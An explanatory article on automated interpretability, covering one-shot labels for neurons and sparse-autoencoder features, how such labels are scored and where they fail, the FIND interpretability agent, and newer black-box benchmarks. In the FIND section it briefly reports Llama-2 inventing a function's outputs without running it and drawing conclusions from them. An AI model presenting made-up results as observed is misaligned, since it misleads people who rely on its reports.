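# Automated Experimental Design for Interpreting Neural Networks

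## What is being explained, and how one-shot labelling works

A neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do, and much of it consists of taking a network apart and describing the parts in words. For years people wrote the descriptions by hand or had software pick from a list of ready-made concepts. Language models now do much of this work, usually by reading a fixed set of examples and writing a short phrase, called a one-shot label. Newer systems, called interpretability agents, run experiments. In these systems a language model, called the backbone, proposes what some part of another network does, builds inputs or interventions to test the proposal, reads the results and revises the proposal.

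### Neurons, features, heads and circuits

A component is any part of a network under study. The smallest is the neuron, which takes in many numbers and outputs one, called its activation on that input. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate activation at each token.

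Many neurons are less tidy. Another in the same work responds to dog faces and to cupcakes, which makes it polysemantic: two unrelated patterns share one unit. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal state $h$ from a few active units out of a very large stock:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

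The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, and nearly all its entries are zero on any token. Each entry is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the network's internal state. One feature of GPT-2 Small has the label "references related to Marvel and DC superheroes" on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and examples.

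An attention head moves information between token positions. Some heads in translation models attend to the neighbouring word, and others attend to grammatically related words. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. In 2024 EleutherAI, an open research group, labelled the features of a small circuit that Pythia, a family of small language models, uses to classify short biographies. The circuit's early features activate on pronouns and gendered names. A later feature activates on function words and punctuation marks that have nothing obvious in common, but it makes "she", "her" and "herself" more likely as the next word.

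Doing this by hand for a whole network is impractical. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. One person spending five minutes on each would need about thirteen working years. SAEs raise the count further. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, over five million in all.

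### The one-shot pipeline

The automated substitute runs the network over a large corpus and records the component's activations. It keeps the inputs that activate the component most strongly, called exemplars, and asks a language model, the explainer, what they have in common. The explainer's answer is the label. The method scores the label by how well a reader who has only the label can predict the component's activations on other inputs.

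The prompt that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer includes a demonstration with three excerpts, which contain the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The active tokens are marked, and their strengths are listed underneath. The sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with a positive tone. The explainer cannot test whether a gloomy idiom would also activate the feature.

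Hernandez and colleagues built an early version of this pipeline for image networks, under the name MILAN. Earlier tools could only choose among fixed concepts, so they had no way to report a neuron for splashes of water unless someone had put splashes on the list. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, masked to show the active regions, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises

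$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of exemplars. The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe those regions with $d$. The second penalises phrases that people would use for any neuron at all, and $\lambda$, set at 0.2, controls how heavily. Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 descriptions that paid workers wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks. On four held-out networks MILAN's labels agreed better with human descriptions than those of the older fixed-vocabulary tools, though it called some brass instruments noodle dishes, and in the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes it missed the cupcakes.

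Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They ran the network on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the top 20 for each neuron, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over half a per cent reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bills and colleagues also found that scores rose when GPT-4 carried out a small experiment, thinking up possible counterexamples and revising its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

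Paulo and colleagues moved the pipeline to SAE features and open models, and released it as a library called Delphi. They collect activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they show Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token excerpts. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Scoring the labels had been the expensive part, and most of their work went into making it cheaper.

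### Three ways to score a label

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the component activates on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Predicting an activation for every token is slow. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $3,600 for the cheaper of two variants and $18,700 for the other.

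For their detection score, at $588, the reader (again a language model) gets the label and five texts at a time, and picks out the texts that activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, at $676, some tokens in each text are marked, and the reader judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Of the scores they compared with human ratings of labels, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with those ratings (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

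Detection can fail in two directions, and the standard measures keep them apart. Let TP be the number of texts that the label picks out and that do activate the feature, FP the number that it picks out wrongly, and FN the number of activating texts that it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

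EleutherAI illustrates the two faults with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The ten invented texts below are shown with the predictions based on a label that is too broad and one that is too narrow.

| Text | Activates? | Label: the word "stop" | Label: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now. | yes | yes | yes |
| Please don't stop reading. | yes | yes | yes |
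| The rain won't stop. | yes | yes | no |
| She won't stop talking. | yes | yes | no |
| The bus stop has moved. | no | yes | no |
| We had to stop for petrol. | no | yes | no |
| Stop at the red light. | no | yes | no |
| I don't like tea. | no | no | no |
| The shop opens at nine. | no | no | no |
| He won the race. | no | no | no |

The broad label has precision 4/7, or 0.57, recall 1.00 and $F_1$ 0.73. The narrow one has precision 1.00, recall 0.50 and $F_1$ 0.67. EleutherAI reports detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct among activating texts and the share correct among the rest. Both labels score 0.75 on that measure, the broad one because it wrongly accepts half of the non-activating texts and the narrow one because it misses half of the activating texts.

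Only the three middle texts lower the broad label's scores. Texts like these would hardly ever turn up in a random draw from a corpus, since most sentences do not contain "stop". If three random sentences replaced them, the broad label would score 1.00 on every measure. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision, and weaker still as features become rarer and more specific.

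Fuzzing has a weakness too, because it can give a vague label a high score. Paulo and colleagues report a feature with a vague label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. A reader who sees the word "is" already marked can agree that it is such a verb, but does worse than chance when asked which sentences activate the feature.

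### Labelling in 2026

This method has remained in use through several generations of explainer. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) still describes the prominent approach as running a corpus through the model, collecting the top examples and having a language model summarise them. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives GPT-5 the 15 responses that activate each feature most and asks for their shared traits. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing method for vision features as the same procedure with images, sometimes with a heatmap over the active regions. Some users have grown cautious about the labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its labels as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names.

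Newer labelling methods give the explainer more evidence or use a stronger explainer. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a Neuronpedia method that also shows the explainer which tokens a feature promotes and which tokens come right after the activation peaks. The older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers", but the next token was "8" in every exemplar, and the new method labels it "say 8". Stronger explainers also help. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels by generative accuracy, which is how often new text written from a label activates the feature. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o-mini reached 28%, while labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reached 49%, so about half the texts written from the better labels still failed to activate the feature.

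Other methods label a feature without looking at its exemplars. Meng and colleagues insert a feature's direction into a language model's internal state and train the model to describe what the direction means. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* trains two models together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn the text back into an activation, and scores the pair on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on SAE features and got passable labels for some of them, but they had no theory of why it works and warned that the models confabulate. These methods need little compute once trained, but they too produce a label in one pass. Meng and colleagues' verbaliser is also trained on labels derived from exemplars, so it can inherit their errors.

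Those errors are common. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random Neuronpedia features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples showed no coherent pattern, which reflects on the features or the exemplars more than on the explainer. Of the other 45, the public label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. The sample covers only one layer of one model, but *Follow the Features* (2026) found similar problems in November among its four most important features for the same family of SAEs. One had no explanation, and another had a label that did not fit its examples.

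### Why exemplars mislead

The examples that activate a feature most strongly may look different from the rest. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations all concern buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The label drawn from those examples scored 0.74 on detection. Examples sampled from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label that covered them scored 0.93. For another feature, whose top examples plainly concerned food and leftovers, the wider sample made the label worse. The explainer produced a label about prepositions and articles, and detection fell from 0.89 to 0.54. Switching from one fixed way of sampling to another can therefore improve some labels while making others worse.

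A more basic problem is that nobody has looked for counterexamples to the label. He et al. describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence about an HTML template, written to fit that label, produced an activation of zero. The feature concerns the programming language Dart, and a sentence full of Dart terms produced an activation of 135, compared with a previous recorded maximum of about 81. The label fits the exemplars because Dart code is a kind of code, but testing one text in another programming language would have shown that the label was too broad.

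Exemplars also don't show how a component affects the network's output, only which inputs its activity correlates with. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a neuron that activates on full stops might help produce the capital letter that follows, or it might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

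A label that fits a feature's inputs can still mislead people who want to use the feature. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a Qwen3-1.7B feature that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from its top examples. They steered the model by adding multiples of the feature's direction to its internal state. If the label described the feature's effect, stronger steering should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to zero at the strongest setting, and halfway to that setting the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of the halfway answers were fully coherent, so some of the change came from steering damaging the model's output. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we", without this damage.

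### Testing labels for false positives, misses and causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined how much this matters for the highest-scoring GPT-4 labels. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

The authors built two sets of sentences for each label. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers, placed each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. To find misses, they searched a corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covers them. A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid, and the authors removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

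Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and $F_1$ 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random got an $F_1$ of zero, so the GPT-4 labels do carry information. But more than a third of the activations they predict do not occur, and they miss half of the actual activations. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. A neuron for colour words activated on violet and pink but not on magenta, and it also activated in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. Within this top group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with $F_1$, so it was no guide to label quality.

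The paper explains the gap with a small calculation. The simulation score is computed from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label reads "2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error can affect the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random texts. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the error goes undetected 99.5% of the time.

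To test causal effect, Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL solves reliably. For example, the model continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They then used activation patching, which reruns the model on the same prompt but replaces a neuron's activation with the value it had on another prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. They patched groups of neurons of increasing size, using numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. They chose some groups by GPT-4's labels and scores, some at random, and some by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

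Neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons chosen by activation. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer in any task. That result is evidence against neurons as units more than against labels, since a network can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons, and most labelling now targets SAE features rather than neurons like GPT-2 XL's. The comparison with selection by activation is stronger evidence against the labels, because the activations contained the information needed to pick out causally important neurons and the labels did not preserve it.

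Labels are hard to test partly because of their wording. Over 30% of the labels in the GPT-2 dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say what would refute "mentions of pizza and related food items". *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free prose with a structured language for labels. More precise labels are easier to test, although they still need testing. The paper reports that its descriptions are as accurate as free-prose ones, and are shorter and more consistent.

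### What an experiment adds

All the scores above are computed after the label is written, and none of them changes it. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "years" does not activate on 2003, but the label stayed the same. An experimenter would use that result to choose the next tests, trying 1999, then 2001, then 1850 to find where the activations stop. In the Dart case, after a zero on the HTML sentence, the experimenter would try Python, then Java, and eventually the right language.

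MAIA, a 2024 agent for vision models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, proposes images, examines the activations they produce and designs new images in response. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing hypotheses about a language-model feature and tests them in a loop. Both systems use the last result to choose the next input, so they can search for inputs that a random sample would almost never contain.

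## The experimental loop, followed through on functions with known answers

An agent that chooses its own inputs can choose them badly, and this is hard to notice with a real neuron because nobody knows for certain what the neuron does. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by testing their Automated Interpretability Agent on functions they had built themselves, so they could compare each explanation with the right answer. The agent is simpler than later ones such as MAIA, and its published runs are short enough to follow query by query.

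### The loop

The agent is a language model with one tool, a command that runs a hidden function on inputs the model chooses and returns the outputs. The agent forms a hypothesis about the function from the evidence it has, chooses inputs to test the hypothesis, runs the function on them and revises the hypothesis to fit the outputs. It repeats these steps until it decides to stop and write a description of the function.

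In the basic version, the agent starts with no observations, so its first inputs are guesses. For functions that take words, the prompt recommends a diverse and random selection and warns that the function may respond to more than one concept. It encourages many tests but sets no minimum. The run ends as soon as the agent writes its description, with no further step to check it against the outputs already collected.

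### A run that finds a concept

In one run, the backbone was GPT-4 and the hidden concept was road transport. The function returned a number between 0 and 1, higher for words more closely associated with the concept. GPT-4 made four queries.

| Query | Words with outputs above 0.1 | Words with outputs near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
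| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

After the first query, the function could have been responding to machines, metal objects or expensive possessions. The four emotion words in the second query could hardly separate these possibilities, but the other two words helped. Bicycle returned 0.41 and airplane only 0.001, which was evidence against machines in general. GPT-4 guessed that the function responded to transport and tried other kinds. Bus scored as high as car, boat returned almost nothing, and walking and running ruled out movement on foot. The last query compared two more road vehicles with a helicopter (0.001), a submarine and a spaceship. GPT-4 stopped after trying 25 words and reported that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles.

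This label is nearly right, and it is more specific than "transport" because GPT-4 went on to test boats and helicopters. But "train" returned only 0.13 even though a train is a ground vehicle, so GPT-4 had evidence for a narrower label and did not use it. In another respect the label may be too narrow, because although every word with a high output was a vehicle, GPT-4 never tried a word like "motorway" or "traffic light".

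### A run that finds a step and misplaces it

For functions on numbers, the agent has to write code as well as a description. In the second published run the hidden function was

$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\right) + 5.2$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve. This version stays at about 9.7 until shortly before $x = 5.7$, drops steeply, and then stays at about 0.7.

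GPT-4 first tested the two ends and the middle of the permitted range. It got 9.7 at −128, 9.69995 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. Six more points gave 9.7 at −50 and below, and 0.7 at 50 and above. GPT-4 concluded that the behaviour must change somewhere between −50 and 50, and ran the function on every integer in that range. The outputs showed a clear step, falling from 8.05 at 5 to 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

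So far this was good experimental work. The write-up was wrong, however. GPT-4 reported that the function falls between −6 and 0, with some noise, and is flat for all positive $x$. For the falling part it wrote

$$g(x) = 9.7 - 9\left(\frac{x+6}{6}\right)^2, \qquad -6 < x \le 0$$

This formula gives 0.7 at $x = 0$, where the first query had returned 9.69995. The function also has no noise, though the prompt had said there might be some. GPT-4 did add that the polynomial was an assumption and could be improved. Comparing the formula with the 101 outputs GPT-4 had collected would have revealed the mistake.

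### How FIND builds its functions

FIND, short for Function Interpretation and Description, contains 2,275 functions. A thousand take numbers, a thousand take strings of characters, and 275 take words or names. FIND starts from simple functions and complicates many of them in ways that resemble what happens in trained networks.

Some numeric functions are sums or products of two simpler ones. Others have random noise in their outputs, or are small neural networks that only approximate the original formula. Some are corrupted over part of their range, where random values close to the function's mean replace the normal ones. Each of these treatments affects about 15% of the numeric functions. A corrupted interval can be as short as 5 units in a range of 256, so widely spaced queries can miss it.

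Most of the string functions combine two operations. For example, one function moves the last letter of a word forward in the alphabet and then reverses the word, which turns "apple" into "flppa".

The functions on words imitate components of a language model, and another language model, Vicuna-13B, computes them. For the road transport function, a hidden prompt tells Vicuna to answer 1 if the input is related to road transport and 0 otherwise. The output is

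$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The 0.41 for "bicycle" therefore means that Vicuna was unsure. Of these functions, 140 respond to one concept, or entity, and 60 respond to either of two unrelated ones, in imitation of polysemantic neurons. The other 75 apply a factual relation, such as country to capital. Fifty of the relations have an exception built in, so that a function might return "undefined" for every country in Asia.

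For these functions the known answer is the instruction given to Vicuna, which doesn't always match what Vicuna does. On average, the entity functions return 0.85 for words people had listed as related to the concept and 0.08 for words from other lists. A few are much less selective, such as the art function, which averages 0.46 on words from other lists, and the lighthouse function, which averages only 0.49 on words from its own list. An agent could describe the behaviour of such a function accurately and still lose marks.

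### How FIND scores an explanation

For numeric functions, FIND compares the agent's code $g$ with the true function $f$ over the range from −128 to 128:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

This is the normalised mean squared error, and the code succeeds if it is below 0.1. Code can therefore pass despite large local errors. GPT-4's formula for the tanh function is badly wrong at about a dozen of the 257 integers in the range, but its error over all of them is only about 0.04, so it would pass. A formula that put the step 15 units from its true place would also pass. The test for string functions is stricter, since the code has to reproduce the exact output on ten test inputs.

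The authors score descriptions in words with what they call a unit test. A separate model, the evaluator, reads the description and three items, and picks the item that fits. One item belongs to the function and the other two come from other functions of the same type. For example, given a description of the function for Greek mythology, the evaluator might have to choose among Athena, skiing and GPU. Each function gets ten trials, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The evaluator is a version of Vicuna that the authors trained for this task. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with those of human judges.

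A vague description can score well on the unit test. If a function responds only to road vehicles, the description "transport" is still enough to pick a bus over a goddess and a graphics chip. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on the unit test, while its code matched the true outputs for only 23% of the functions. The test is also poor at detecting missed exceptions. When a relation has a corrupted region, only two of the ten trials come from that region, so a description that omits the exception can still be right on the other eight. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agent almost always missed the exception, yet its descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of relations without exceptions.

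### The results

The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The paper gives this overall figure without showing the calculation. Success varied widely by function type and measure. On numeric functions, GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time, despite the generous threshold.

The authors compared three procedures for entities and relations. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, the same language model wrote a one-shot label from the function's outputs on ten supplied exemplars. The authors call this second procedure MILAN, after the image labeller, though it uses no part of the original system. In the third, the agent started with the ten exemplars and could then run its own experiments. The scores are average results on the unit test.

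| Backbone | Entities: agent alone | Entities: one-shot | Entities: both | Relations: agent alone | Relations: one-shot | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

On entities, GPT-4 did far better with ten exemplars and no experiments than with experiments and no exemplars. Adding experiments to the exemplars brought no gain, although the evaluator scored 0.98 when given the true descriptions, so 0.89 left room for improvement. On relations, experiments alone did slightly better than exemplars alone, and combining them did clearly better than either.

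One likely reason for the difference is that the relations are easier to find by chance. Many of them take countries, cities or well-known people as inputs, and the prompt for relations suggests trying places, events and people. The agent therefore has a fair chance of getting an informative answer early and can use its remaining queries to work out the rule.

Llama-2 failed at a more basic step, often making up the function's outputs without running it. Given a function that responded to journalism, it reported made-up values of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" and concluded that the function responded to physical objects. It averaged 1.4 exchanges with the function per run, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

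### The breadth-of-search problem

The road transport run went well partly because "car" was among the first six words. Schwettmann and colleagues observed that language models tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These words don't help identify a function for arachnids or for *The New York Times*.

If a fraction $p$ of the words that an agent might try activate the function, the chance that $n$ random tries all miss is $(1-p)^n$. With 25 tries, as in the road transport run, that chance is 7% for a function that responds to one word in ten and 78% for one that responds to one word in a hundred. For an obscure concept the chance is higher still, because the agent tends to try ordinary words rather than choosing at random. Revising the guesses doesn't help at this stage either. When every output is near zero, the agent can't tell which guess came closest, so it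 has no basis for choosing the next one.

Exemplars solve this problem by giving the agent a place to start. GPT-3.5's score on entities rose from 0.39 to 0.88 when it began with them, almost matching GPT-4's. Most of the difference between the two models therefore seems to have come from how well they found the first relevant words.

However, the comparison favors the one-shot method. The exemplars came from lists that people had written for each concept, and every set of ten contained two relevant words and eight distractors, so the one-shot labeller received exactly what the lone agent had to search for. Exemplars for a real neuron come from searching a corpus and can mislead, as they did with the feature for buffers that also activated on "Buffy". Two typical examples picked by people who know the concept are much cleaner evidence. The FIND scores show how much a good starting point helps,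 but they probably overstate how well one-shot labels would do on real components.

The same problem recurs on a smaller scale after the agent has found the main behaviour. Tamar Rott Shaham, who co-led the work, says in MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that the agents often overlooked details in noisy or irregular regions, probably because they sampled them too little. For example, an agent that has confirmed the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya has little reason to suspect that the function returns "undefined" for South American countries until it happens to try Peru or Brazil.

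### Similar tasks with newer models

All of these scores are from 2023, and no results on FIND from 2025 or 2026 models seem to be public. Other researchers have since set newer models similar problems, with hidden programs, ciphers, game strategies and computer chips in place of imitation neurons. (Benchmarks made of neural circuits with known functions are a separate line of work, since they let an agent intervene on the inside.)

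Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether choosing the inputs helps. They asked GPT-4o to infer hidden list-processing programs, formal languages and equations. When it saw only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving with more data. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further inputs itself. They then gave GPT-4o the chosen inputs and their outputs as ready-made data, and it did worse than when it had run the queries. In this condition GPT-4o also did not analyze results between queries, so the benefit may come from thinking about each result as much as from choosing the next input.

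There is less evidence that models change course in response to what they find. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) built 96 hidden systems and tested 19 models on them. OpenAI's o3 did best. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini either saw each output immediately or saw none until the last query. Their scores on circuits and ciphers were about the same either way. Some of the queries were also poor. On a zigzag cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent four of its ten queries on single letters, which have nothing to rearrange, and it got none of the test messages right.

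The search narrows further when models look for results that agree with their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Most models mainly proposed triples that fit their guess. Among six models that reason before answering, prompts to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the six, succeeded 73% of the time without these prompts and gained only about five percentage points with them.

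Telling a model to explore more may not be enough, since models already say that they intend to. In the biochemical design tasks of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they expressed the intention had no detectable relation to how novel their experiments were. When they were given a tool that estimated uncertainty, stronger intentions did go with more novel experiments. Not all recent models explore too little, though. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that three models spent too many noisy measurements on candidates they had already tested, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

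Another remedy is to have an algorithm choose the inputs instead of the model. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) had language models write many candidate programs and used an algorithm to pick the input whose output would best narrow them down. The search stops when one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the estimated probability. They tested this method on the 1,114 hidden Python functions of *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent normally chooses its own queries. The algorithm improved accuracy for five of six open models, by up to 22 percentage points, and reduced it for the sixth. Many runs stopped too early because the language model had put too much probability on a wrong program from the start. All six models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gain might be different for a leading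 model.

When an agent already has plenty of varied evidence, its own experiments may add little. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) had models reconstruct hidden game-playing programs. In each round a model watched 20 games, which served much the same purpose as the exemplars in FIND, and could also design opponents to provoke particular behaviour. The paper measured how far the reconstructed program's actions were from the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Designing opponents reduced the average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, but only from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, and made almost no difference for two weaker models.

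The most recent of these tests is also the hardest. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to work out what a simulated chip does by sending signals to its pins, and then to submit a working replacement. In the black-box setting, most pins had no meaningful names. GPT-6-Astra's replacement passed every hidden test in 20 of 54 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5's did so in 21. The other four models together succeeded in 10 of 216 attempts.

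In one successful attempt, GPT-6-Astra held the input constant and noticed one nonzero result for every 1,024 samples. It inferred from this and the pattern of memory accesses that the chip was computing a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. It then varied the inputs to find the scaling and rounding rules, and built a replacement that passed all 101 tests. It followed the same loop as in the road transport run, but on a far more complicated function.

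Recognising the function was often easier than reproducing it. Across all six models, the agents identified the specific type of circuit in 183 of 324 black-box attempts, but only 44 of those attempts led to a perfect replacement. Some of the others failed because the agent couldn't reproduce the timing or produced a circuit that never signalled a result. Others failed on inputs that the agent had never tried. On a network chip, Claude Opus 5.5 carefully tested addresses near the edge of the local network but failed 25 of the 169 tests because it hadn't tried 255.255.255.255, which the chip treats as a special case. GPT-6-Astra failed two tests on the same chip because it had never sent a rare kind of address request. In another run, where the pin descriptions named the protocol, it tried 12 request codes, found the missing reply and passed every test.

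## Forming rival hypotheses and choosing tests that separate them

Exemplars give an agent a place to start, but several descriptions usually fit them. If "can't" appears in all of a feature's strongest texts, the feature may respond to that word, to any contraction of "not", to negation in general or to informal speech. An agent that considers only one of these can test it many times without finding out that another is right. It needs rival hypotheses and inputs on which their predictions differ.

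### Where hypotheses come from

Most agents take their first hypotheses from exemplars. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for SAE features that reads the ten strongest exemplars and writes four hypotheses. Their prompt requires claims specific enough to test, such as that a feature responds to Python import statements rather than to programming. At least one must be a negative control, a claim about what does not activate the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can also start from a user's suggestion or an existing label.

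The way a hypothesis fails often suggests the next one. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. The party associated with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" depends on which party holds the majority, and so can change between sessions, but earlier one-pass methods had linked the phrase simply to Republican speakers. In the paper's system, one language model proposes a hypothesis, another tests it while controlling for other variables, and the first then revises it based on the p-value and effect size. SAGE likewise records every hypothesis, test text and activation, and consults the record when writing the next test.

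Hypotheses can also come from comparing two sets of text, which helps when nobody knows which component to study. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system runs Spanish and non-Spanish prompts through the model and looks for features that activate more on the Spanish ones. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

### Comparing early and late training

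Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of comparison to find out how a model's behaviour changed during training. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, by rewarding it for gaining territory. Their hypotheses are about the model's behaviour, not its components. The SAE features came from a different model, Gemma 3 27B, which read the game transcripts, and served as tags on the text.

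The hypotheses came from summaries of games, single features and groups of features. For the summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the games and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed trends from the condensed versions. For the single features, a language model labeled SAE features whose activity rose or fell over training. For the groups, a language model sorted the labels by meaning after those it had rated uninteresting were discarded. One group, of features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, led to the hypothesis that the model being trained increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

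To test a hypothesis, language-model judges read two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and said which was which, once without the hypothesis and once with it. The paper counts a hypothesis as significant if it is both interpretable and useful for this prediction. The paper also reports two user studies. In one, three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. In the other, 32 volunteers did the same early-or-late task as the judges.

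| Source of hypotheses | Significant with model judges | Developers: worth exploring | Developers: clear enough to apply | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 7 of 12 |

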